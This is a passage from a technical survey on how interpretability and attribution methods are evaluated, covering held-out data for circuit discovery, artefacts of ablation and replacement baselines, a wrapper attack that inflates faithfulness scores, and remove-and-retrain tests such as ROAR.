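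They have a point about detection. In the 144-head example, a researcher can correct for the number of tests by requiring each head's effect to be at least 3.4 standard errors instead of the usual 1.6. If no head has any effect, the chance that at least one passes is about 5%. The researcher can therefore conclude that a head that passes probably matters, without using a second data set. Vul and colleagues accepted this in principle but doubted that researchers were applying the corrections properly.

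Even with a corrected threshold, the estimated size of the effect is too large. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agrees that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blames small samples combined with strict thresholds. A head with a true effect of 2 standard errors passes the threshold of 3.4 in only about 8% of experiments, and in those experiments its measured effect averages about 3.85, nearly twice the true value. This is a problem for circuit papers because they usually make claims about size, such as how much of a behaviour a few heads account for.

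The simplest remedy is to select on one subset of the data and measure on the rest. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomised experiments, notes that this removes the winner's curse but leaves less data for each step, so the estimate is less precise and the selection may miss the real winner. Swapping the two subsets and averaging the results recovers some of the precision. Kriegeskorte and colleagues say the selection must be redone from scratch each time the subsets swap roles.

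Researchers can also estimate the bias and subtract it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this for AI leaderboards, where the top model ranks first partly by luck. In 200 random splits of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, the model that won on one half scored on average 1.96 percentage points higher on that half than on the other. Subtracting a bias estimate, calculated by resampling the half used to pick the winner, reduced the gap to 0.18 points.

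A held-out set stops being independent if researchers keep adjusting their method after seeing results on that set. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which examines how language models explain their own answers, guards against this by splitting its data three ways. The researchers developed the method on 202 items, used another 298 to check that it ran properly, then froze the protocol and ran it once on the remaining 1,616. They also chose which layer to intervene on without looking at any intervention results.

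### Five heads in GPT-2 small

Juli Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* applies this kind of split to attention heads in GPT-2 small. In its copying task, the model sees four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. Huang generated 200 such prompts and, before measuring anything, held out half of them. She zeroed each head in turn and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). She chose as candidates the five heads with the largest effects on the other half, the discovery set.

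| Heads | Mean effect on held-out prompts (nats) |
|---|---|
| Top five from the discovery half | 0.412 |
| Five random heads | 0.029 |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

An effect of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. The figures for the other heads are each averages over 1,000 random draws, and no draw of either kind reached 0.412. This gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws.

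The ranking of all 144 heads on one half of the data had a correlation of 0.974 with the ranking on the other half, so chance had little influence on which heads were selected. By the formula above, the top heads should keep about 97% of their measured effect on fresh data. This is only a rough estimate, because 0.974 is a rank correlation and real effects need not be normally distributed. Selecting and testing on the same data would probably have changed the result very little here, but Huang could only know that by splitting the data.

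The 0.412 is an average over ablations of one head at a time. It doesn't measure what the five heads do together, and this method would miss a head whose backup takes over when that head is ablated.

Huang then tested whether the five heads matter specifically for copying. She zeroed them on simple addition problems, which GPT-2 small always gets wrong, and measured the log-probability of the right answer. It fell by about 0.27 nats, roughly two thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the two effects was 0.139 nats, and random sets of heads produced a difference at least that large about 8% of the time (p = 0.078). She repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result. The effect on copying again exceeded both controls, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

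So zeroing these heads reliably harms copying, but there is no good evidence that copying is their function. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where damage can affect every later layer. By contrast, in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, zeroing the top five heads affected copying by 0.492 nats more than addition, and no random set of heads matched this (p = 0.001).

The naive zero ablation that picked five entirely different heads comes from the same experiment. Huang found it while auditing existing code. It zeroes a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output, after the layer has mixed all the heads together. Testing on held-out prompts would do little to catch this kind of mistake, because the same code would zero the same wrong slice on every new prompt. Huang guarded against it with automatic tests that check exactly which activations change.

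### What fresh prompts leave unchanged

We can think of a measured effect as a sum:

measured effect = contribution to the behaviour + artefact of the ablation + sampling noise

Testing on held-out prompts from the same source changes the noise but keeps any consistent artefact. The correlation of 0.974 therefore shows that the noise was small, but not how much of the rest is contribution and how much is artefact.

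Splitting the data therefore doesn't remove the circularity when selection and testing use the same operation. In the toy classifier, occlusion will wrongly give "great" and "superb" scores of zero on any new review that contains both, and a test that deletes single words will again match those scores perfectly.

The unnatural replacement value also remains a problem. Huang acknowledges that part of the 0.412 nats could come from the model's reaction to the unfamiliar zeros, and she did not repeat the experiment with mean or resample ablation.

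Third, the prompt template survives. In all 200 copying prompts, the right answer is the word just before the full stop. A head that attends to that position would do as well as one that finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word after it. Prompts that change the pattern, and not just the words, could distinguish these two heads.

### Circuits on variants of their own task

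In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how well circuits found with one template work on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and found circuits for them in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each circuit contained the top 5% of edges as ranked by EAP-IG, the gradient-based method from the animacy study.

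They then ran each circuit on held-out prompts from other variants of its task that differed in one respect, such as word order. They scored faithfulness as 1 when the circuit matched the full model and 0 when it did no better than the fully ablated model. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored lower than the circuit found on the new variant and the gap was larger than resampling the test prompts could explain.

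| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 100 of the 272 transfers failed, some after only small changes to the prompt. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" scored 0.52 when the sentence began "When John and Mary" instead, while the circuit found on that second version scored 0.85 on it. In the other direction, the loss was 0.04. Changing the names to "Person X" and "Person Y" made transfer fail in both directions in all three models.

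In an entity-binding task, the model must identify which object is in which box. With eight boxes, the circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit for the eighth box scored 0.93 on those questions. An ordinary held-out test on questions about the first box would not have revealed this gap.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report similar findings in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues suspect that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find.

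But two circuits can have different edges and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept a copying task fixed and varied only how common the copied tokens were. The 75 circuits they found in five models differed by token frequency. Yet in every model but the smallest, the edges shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The choice of sample also affects which edges a circuit includes. When Rai and colleagues found circuits on two halves of the same variant, the two circuits shared only 58% of their combined edges. The median overlap was almost the same, at 54%, between variants whose circuits transferred in both directions.

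Running a circuit on another template's prompts is therefore better evidence than comparing edges, provided the test keeps only the circuit's edges. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of the selected components. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Some circuits also work on data that wasn't used to select them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a subject–verb agreement circuit that moved the model's preference 83% of the way to its target on the original template. It moved the preference 81% to 88% of the way on most altered versions of the template, 82% with new subjects and 85% with new verbs. The exception was the simplest template. Its activations did not work well in the other templates, although activations from the other templates worked in it.

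Mixing many templates in the discovery data may not avoid the problem. Rai and colleagues tested an extreme version in Llama-3.1-8B, using a half-and-half mixture of addition and entity binding. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the two specialised circuits. Nearly all its edges came from one or both of those circuits, so it had apparently combined two mechanisms into one. It would pass a held-out test on the same mixture, and its score would not show that the model handles the two kinds of prompt differently.

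## How much of the score comes from unnatural inputs?

Fresh data can't remove an artefact of ablation, because the test damages every new input in the same way. The damage is easy to see when the test removes words or pixels. A classifier trained on whole film reviews receives only "a film" or a row of mask tokens, and one trained on photographs receives a photograph with grey squares in it. These inputs are out of distribution, so training never determined how the model should respond to them.

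### Lost information or damaged input?

Suppose that removing the top-ranked words R lowers a classifier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.55, for a comprehensiveness of 0.40. Now imagine another classifier, g, that treats whole sentences exactly as f does but has also learned to read incomplete ones. We can then split the score in two:

f(x) − f(x without R) = [f(x) − g(x without R)] + [g(x without R) − f(x without R)]

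The first bracket is the information lost by removing the words, and the second is the change in f's output caused by the unnatural input. If g's confidence is 0.75, each bracket is 0.20. The second bracket can also have the opposite sign from the first and hide a real loss of information.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, credit the clearest version of this argument to Hooker and colleagues, who proposed ROAR, but find it too weak. They argue that the output of f, the model we want to explain, unambiguously fell because someone replaced the words, and that a classifier that can process incomplete sentences is a different model.

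Hase and colleagues' own objection is that explanations based on unnatural inputs are "socially misaligned", meaning they don't convey the kind of information people expect. Readers expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's output on an input unlike any in its training depends largely on other things, such as its random starting weights and the designer's choice of settings.

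They give the example of a BERT model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. If we explain its outputs by replacing each word with a mask token, we always subtract the same number, f(mask), which no training example influenced. Say that f("superb") is 0.97. If one training run happens to leave f(mask) at 0.50 and another at 0.90, the importance of "superb" will be 0.47 or 0.07, even if both models classify every real word identically. A metric that also uses the mask token subtracts the same accidental number, so it will confirm whichever importance score the method gave.

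### What to put in place of a word or pixel

Every replacement value rests on an assumption about what the model will treat as missing.

| Replacement | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the word | The model can read a shorter, broken sentence | The grammar and the positions of other words change too |
| Mask token | The model treats the token as an unknown word | The model may never have seen the token in training |
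| Blocking attention to the word or image patch | The rest of the input makes sense without it | The gap may itself be unfamiliar, and the model must be a transformer |
| Zero | Zero means "nothing" to the model | Black pixels can be evidence for a class |
| Mean | An average value is neutral | A flat patch has edges, and the average may resemble no real input |
| Blur | The model relies on fine detail | Coarse shapes and colours survive |
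| Generated infill | The generator leaves the evidence out | The generator may put the evidence back |

Hase and colleagues compared five ways to replace words removed from a text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds each on two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and measured how far accuracy fell. Because they removed the same words each time, they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each replacement was. Accuracy fell least when they blocked attention or used the mask token. With BERT on film reviews, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Averaging over words that BERT proposes, as the attribution method Marg does, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, even though it produces the most natural-looking text. Mask tokens remain common. For example, *Enhancing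 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses them to compute both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 replacement values for images. It argues that a good value should remove information while keeping the image close to the training data, measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. None of the existing values did both well, and those that removed more information pushed images further from the training data. For most of the values, the network still confidently predicted a class when the image consisted entirely of the replacement value.

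Tests that use generated infill to keep inputs natural can still fail. Picard and colleagues show this with a well-known example, a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation highlights the snow. When the test removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow, because the rest of the image still shows a dog in a wintry scene. The classifier's output barely changes, so the correct explanation gets a bad score.

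Their alternative is to make a blank for each model by optimising an image until the input to the model's last layer is zero. This blank offered a better trade-off than the other values, though the optimiser isn't guaranteed to find the best image.

Picard and colleagues also found that insertion, which starts from a blank image, gets on average 80% of its score from images far from the training data, while deletion gets most of its score from fairly familiar ones. Insertion ranked attribution methods much more consistently across replacement values than deletion did. They think this is because insertion gives the highest scores to whichever method gets the model back to familiar images fastest, so the consistency may not be a sign of reliability.

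### A wrapper that changes only the damaged inputs

If a score depends on how a model handles damaged inputs, someone could raise the score by changing only that. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this on datasets from the ERASER benchmark. On Movies, a set of film reviews, the attack works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary BERT classifier and choose an attribution method. The explanation of a review is its top-ranked 10% of words.
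2. For every training review, make two more texts: the explanation alone, and the review without the explanation.
3. Train another BERT model, the detector, to recognise which of the three kinds of text it has received. For the two incomplete kinds, it must also recognise which label the classifier gave the full review.
4. Put both models inside a wrapper. If the detector recognises a full review, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier, so the prediction and the explanation stay the same.
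5. If the detector recognises an explanation alone, the wrapper returns a confidence of 1 in the label. If it recognises a review without its explanation, the wrapper returns 0.

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency. The table uses the original sign, so lower sufficiency is better. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an all-zero input, to the real input.

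| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4. Comprehensiveness rose so much because the original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average without the highlighted words, so the wrapper could lower that confidence a lot. Sufficiency had less room to improve because the classifier was already 85.8% confident with the highlighted words alone. A perfect detector would have raised the scores further, but on Movies the detector was right only 85% to 94% of the time.

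Randomly chosen words contain no information about the classifier, yet with the wrapper they scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness, higher than the 0.38 that LIME scored without it.

The attack proves that two models can behave the same way on real reviews, and have the same explanations for those reviews, yet score 0.18 and 0.89 on comprehensiveness. The higher score correctly describes how the wrapped model responds to deletion, but we can't infer from it which words the model used to classify the full review, because the wrapper plays no part in that classification.

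The attack doesn't show how misleading the score is for an ordinary classifier, which nobody has trained to spot missing words and change its answer.

### Models that nobody has rigged

Hase and colleagues' remedy gives a rough estimate of how much unnatural inputs affect ordinary models. For every input in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on masked inputs. The choice of replacement for the masked words also no longer mattered much.

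They then explained both kinds of model and compared the scores, in percentage points. "Random search" tries random sets of words and keeps the set that scores best. It uses up to about 1,000 model runs per explanation.

| Dataset and metric | Explanation | Standard model | Trained on masked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, comprehensiveness (high is good) | LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| BoolQ, comprehensiveness (high is good) | Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |
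| SNLI, comprehensiveness (high is good) | LIME | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI, comprehensiveness (high is good) | Random search | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| SNLI, sufficiency (low is good) | LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| SNLI, sufficiency (low is good) | Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |

In the last row, random search found small sets of words that made the standard model slightly more confident than the full text did. After the model was trained to handle incomplete text, the best sets left it 15 points less confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the metrics easier to optimise, because a search can more easily find a set of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

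On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell by about 16 points out of 52, or roughly 30%. The share of the score that came from unnatural inputs could differ from this, because the retrained model isn't quite the imaginary g. Training on fragments may also have changed which words it relies on in full texts. The size of the effect also varies a lot, and comprehensiveness on SNLI hardly changed under random search.

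Training the models on masked inputs can also change which method looks better. Without that training, LIME scored 20.0 on SNLI sufficiency, where lower is better, and Anchors, a method that searches for words that almost always preserve the prediction, scored 11.9. With it, LIME did better than Anchors, scoring 27.1 to 31.0.

Explanations can still get misleadingly high scores when the model evaluating them was trained on masked text. Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, a separate model trained on randomly masked text that judges explanations by predicting the label from the highlighted words. To fool it, they took the classifier's predicted label and highlighted the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. Ten such words gave EVAL-X an accuracy of 83.7%, and 100 words gave 92.4%, almost equal to the classifier's own 92.5%. They chose the words using simple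 word counts, so the highlights revealed nothing about how the classifier had reached its answer.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows the effect of damage more directly, using deletion tests on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. The scores below are areas under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention blocked |
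|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

The "black" was darker than anything in the test scans. It destroyed the model's confidence almost equally fast wherever the researchers put it, so the best attribution method beat a random order by only 0.009. When they blocked attention instead, the lead was 0.176. Using the scan's own darkest value also separated the methods well from a random order, which suggests the problem was the extreme value and not the use of a fixed colour.

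Grad-CAM doesn't use attention weights but got the same score as Gradient Attention Rollout, which does. This suggests that blocking attention didn't favour Gradient Attention Rollout. The study covers one task, and the classifier was right on only 57% of the scans.

Zhang and McMillan's optimised heatmaps are a more extreme example, also from ordinary classifiers. Their optimiser could make a completely black image produce the requested label in a vision transformer too, for 99.5% of targets. Switching from a black background to a blurred one didn't help. The unconstrained optimiser beat the version that preserved the network's normal activations by 0.194 on insertion with the black background and by 0.260 with the blurred one. These results show how far insertion can go wrong, but it may not usually go that far wrong, because ordinary attribution methods don't search for such weaknesses.

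### Should the test use the method's own baseline?

A test that replaces pixels with an attribution method's own baseline may favour that method. Picard and colleagues prove that this happens even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels.

Suppose pixel A has a value of 10 and a weight of 1, and pixel B has a value of 2 and a weight of 3. Setting A to zero lowers the output by 10, and setting B to zero lowers it by 6, so A should rank first. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes by an average of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so B should rank first. The order changes because the effect of zeroing a pixel is its weight times its value, while the effect of adding noise depends on the weight and not the value.

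Occlusion and Integrated Gradients therefore get the best possible deletion score for any linear model when the test replaces inputs with zeros. When the test adds noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, score best. The obvious lesson is to avoid replacement values that a method already uses.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. They point out that most attribution methods measure importance relative to a baseline, which gives the scores their meaning, so a test that uses another value can be biased against the method. They also distrust generated infill because the researcher loses precise control over what the test changes.

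The formula for Integrated Gradients shows that both sides have a point:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient along the path from b to x

If the baseline b is black, every black pixel gets a score of exactly zero, because xᵢ − bᵢ = 0. Painting those pixels white may change the output a great deal, but it would be unfair to count this as an error, because Integrated Gradients' scores don't measure the effect of making them white. A test that matches the baseline by painting them black changes nothing, so it confirms the zeros whatever the model does and is circular for those pixels.

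In their own experiments, Cai and colleagues train the model further on the altered images, and they remove pixels by setting them to the baseline of Integrated Gradients. That method beat SmoothGrad and the plain gradient on all three small datasets. They take this as agreement with theory, since only Integrated Gradients explicitly models the absence of a feature. But the result could also be explained by using the same baseline for Integrated Gradients and for removing pixels, since the other two methods have no baseline. Integrated Gradients had its largest lead on handwritten digits, where most of an image is empty background. With a black baseline, some of the pixels chosen by the other methods could already have been black, so removing them would not change the image.

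However, the shared baseline didn't always lead to the best score. When Cai and colleagues tested a transformer trained on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did barely better than random and much worse than SmoothGrad.

Shanklin and colleagues hold that different metrics test different claims. That applies to this dispute too, because the claim being tested depends partly on the comparison inputs. A matching baseline is right for checking a claim such as "compared with a black image, these pixels raised the score", but it is a poor basis for ranking a method that makes this claim above others that don't. For ranking, Wickstrøm and colleagues' proposal to compare methods under many settings is safer, provided that some settings use replacement values that none of the methods use.

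### Soft masking

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to reduce the damage by removing only part of each word's embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the word. In their soft version of comprehensiveness, if a word has an importance score of 0.8, each number in its embedding has an 80% chance of being set to zero. In soft sufficiency, each number has an 80% chance of being kept. Both metrics apply this to every word, so the researcher doesn't have to decide how many words count as the explanation.

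They judged the metrics by how often each one gave an attribution method's explanation a better score than a random one. Averaged over five methods and four datasets, this rate rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Chance would give 0.5, so comprehensiveness ended slightly above chance and sufficiency stayed below it. The comparison also assumes that the methods' explanations are better than random ones, which researchers need the metrics to establish.

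A half-zeroed embedding is also unnatural, and two of the five methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, use zero as their baseline. DeepLift scored highest on soft comprehensiveness, at 0.561, but Integrated Gradients had one of the lowest scores, 0.516, so sharing a zero baseline with the test doesn't seem to explain much.

Soft comprehensiveness also depends on the scale of the scores. It removes 90% of the sentence if a method gives every word a score of 0.9, but only 10% if a method gives every word 0.1. Neither method ranks any word above another, but the first will probably score much better. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports both the soft metrics and the original ones, which at least shows whether a conclusion depends on which set is used.

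### Rewriting the sentence

Another approach replaces the important words with different words that fit. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) trained language models as editors that fill gaps in a sentence to give it a requested label. The test masks the top-ranked 10% of words and uses an editor to turn, say, a positive review into a negative one. If the classifier's answer doesn't change, the test masks another 10%, up to half the sentence. A better attribution method should need fewer replacements to change the answer.

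They checked how natural the results were by calling a text out of distribution if the classifier found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. Here are the percentages for film reviews, with words chosen by the size of their gradients and Gemma-2b, a small Google language model, as the classifier:

| Replacement | Instruction-tuned Gemma | Gemma fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
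| Three editors | 1.4 to 8.3 | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Deletion | 19.9 | 0.3 |
| Attention blocked | 80.9 | 0.1 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 0.0 |

No replacement is neutral for every model. The two that worked best for BERT and RoBERTa, blocking attention and inserting the mask token, were far worse than deletion for the instruction-tuned Gemma model. This makes sense for the mask token, since Gemma, unlike BERT, wasn't trained to fill in missing words.

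The low numbers for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to changes in style. But Hase and colleagues also used fine-tuned classifiers, whose accuracy still depended strongly on the replacement. A text that passes this probability check can still disturb the model's answer.

For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors ranked attribution methods similarly. Their rankings had average correlations of 0.74 to 0.76 with each other, but only 0.48 to 0.57 with those from the other replacements. This agreement doesn't prove that the editors were right, because all three were trained on the same task and could share the same faults. The attribution methods did poorly on this model. On film reviews with one of the editors, the best method needed to mask 40.8% of the words on average, compared with 44.8% for a random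 choice. On news articles, no method consistently beat random.

The editor also creates a problem that deletion doesn't, because it adds evidence for a target label as well as removing evidence for the old one. If a method wrongly ranks "film" first in "a great superb film", the editor can replace "film" with "disaster", and that one edit may change the classifier's answer even though the classifier never relied on "film".

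## Does retraining on the altered data solve the problem?

If a classifier misjudges photographs with blanked-out pixels because it has never seen any, an obvious remedy is to train it on some. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier, and use an attribution method to score every pixel of every image in both the training set and the test set.
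2. In each image, replace the top-scoring t per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier with the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 five times and average the results, because training runs differ.

A good attribution method should identify the pixels that carry the information the classifier needs, so lower accuracy after removing them indicates a better method. For comparison, the researcher also removes the same number of pixels at random.

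Hooker and colleagues ran the test with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on two more specialised collections, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They compared 18 methods and removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels. This took 540 altered datasets, including those for a variant that keeps the top pixels.

### What retraining changes

When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A classifier retrained on photographs altered this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information therefore remained, probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on photographs with missing pixels.

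They also checked ROAR on artificial data with a known answer. Each input x has 16 features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label is positive if z is above zero, and η and ε are noise. Only four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to be removed too.

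This is a success for ROAR if "important" means informative about the label, but less clearly so if it means that the model uses the feature. The noise η appears in all 16 features and is about ten times as large as the signal, so a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. Deleting those 12 features without retraining breaks a calculation that the model performs. Retraining lets the model do the calculation another way, so the score no longer reflects the damage.

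Several popular methods did poorly on the photographs under ROAR. The table shows the retrained classifier's accuracy, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels removed. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over those copies.

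| Ranking (low accuracy is good) | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| No pixels removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than random, and worse than an edge filter that doesn't use the classifier. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. When it was used to remove 90% of the pixels from the Food 101 photographs, accuracy was still 83.1%.

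ROAR remains in use. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible criteria for faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, though they note that the computation needed for retraining has kept it to small-scale work. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 to support a new method. With half the pixels removed, accuracy after retraining fell to about 30%, far lower than for the rival methods. This is good evidence that the method finds pixels that carry information about the class, but weaker evidence that the original classifier used those pixels.

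### Duplicate features

The retrained classifier is a different model from the one the attribution method explained. Hooker and colleagues argue that the test is still meaningful when accuracy drops, because the removed pixels were then very likely informative to the original model too. They accept that the result is ambiguous when accuracy holds, because the method may have chosen useless pixels or other pixels may contain the same information.

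Suppose each input has four features, A, B, C and D, and each feature is +1 or −1. A and B always equal the label, and C and D are random. A classifier relies on A, gives C and D tiny weights by accident, and ignores B. The correct ranking for this classifier is A, C, D, B. We remove the top two features, A and C, by setting them to zero, and retrain.

| Ranking | Right about the classifier? | Accuracy after retraining (low is good) |
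|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, B | Yes | 100% |
| Random order for each input | No | 92% |
| A, B, C, D | No | 50% |

The new classifier switches to B, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. Random removal scores better because it deletes both A and B from one input in six, and the new classifier can only guess on those inputs. A ranking that wrongly puts B second gets the best score.

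Hooker and colleagues recognise that a random ranking can beat the best possible one if a model ignores some of its inputs. They think deep networks avoid this problem because all the features can contribute to a prediction. They also suggest removing pixels at several levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would reveal a group of duplicates.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, found that duplicates did interfere with ROAR on text. If we remove "great" from "The movie is great. I really liked it", a retrained model can still get the sentiment from "liked". Their version, Recursive ROAR, removes some words, retrains, and then applies the attribution method to the new model to choose the next words to remove. In the four-feature example, it removes A first. The new classifier relies on B, so it removes B next,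 and accuracy drops to 50%. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, with the weights of a linear model as the explanation, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal removal order and ordinary ROAR did not. On a set of medical records about diabetes, only the recursive version showed that plain gradients did better than random.

They then tested up to four attribution methods on each of eight text datasets, and no method was consistently the best. On their scale, random removal scores 0%, and a method that destroyed all the usable information at once would score 100%. With RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients came first on SNLI with 56.7%, but on bAbI-1, a simple question-answering task, it scored 48.2%, against 64.2% for plain gradients.

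But the recursive procedure moves even further from the original model, because the second removal in the example tests an explanation of the second classifier. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures how well a method works for an architecture and a task, and that it can't evaluate an explanation of one particular model.

There may also be far more than two copies of the same information. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) considers two images from different classes that a new classifier can tell apart as long as any one pixel differs by enough. One pixel differs by 1, another differs by 2, and the rest hardly differ. One method scores the two pixels 1 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 1. With either method, accuracy stays perfect until both pixels are removed, so ROAR can't be used to determine which method ranked them correctly.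 The paper proposes moving the whole image gradually against the direction of the attribution, then using an image generator to make the result look natural. But the generator then again influences what counts as missing.

### Pixels with negative scores

Cai and colleagues give another reason good methods might fail ROAR. Many methods give a feature a negative score if it counts against the class they are explaining. ROAR removes features from the highest score down, so the most negative ones go last. When 90% of the pixels have been removed, these features can make up most of what remains.

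Suppose there are 100 photographs each of kites, parachutes and boats. A pattern of fabric panels appears in 60 kites, 80 parachutes and no boats. The classifier treats the panels as evidence for "parachute", so they get positive scores in the parachute photographs and negative scores in the kite photographs. ROAR removes the panels from the parachutes and leaves them in the kites. Kites make up 43% of the photographs with panels in the original data and 100% in the altered data, so the new classifier can use the panels to recognise kites.

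Cai and colleagues state this as a theorem about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If two classes share a feature that is stronger evidence for one of them, removal makes the feature more informative about the class where it remains. In the kite example, the mutual information rises from 0.03 to 0.40 bits.

The theorem fails for some features that fit their definition, because the proof relies on an approximation. If the panels appeared in only 5 kites and in all 100 parachutes, their absence would at first suggest that a photograph shows a kite. Removing them from the parachutes eliminates that clue and reduces the information from 0.17 to 0.03 bits. The theorem holds if the feature is at least as common in the class where it remains as in the other classes combined, which covers the cases that matter most here.

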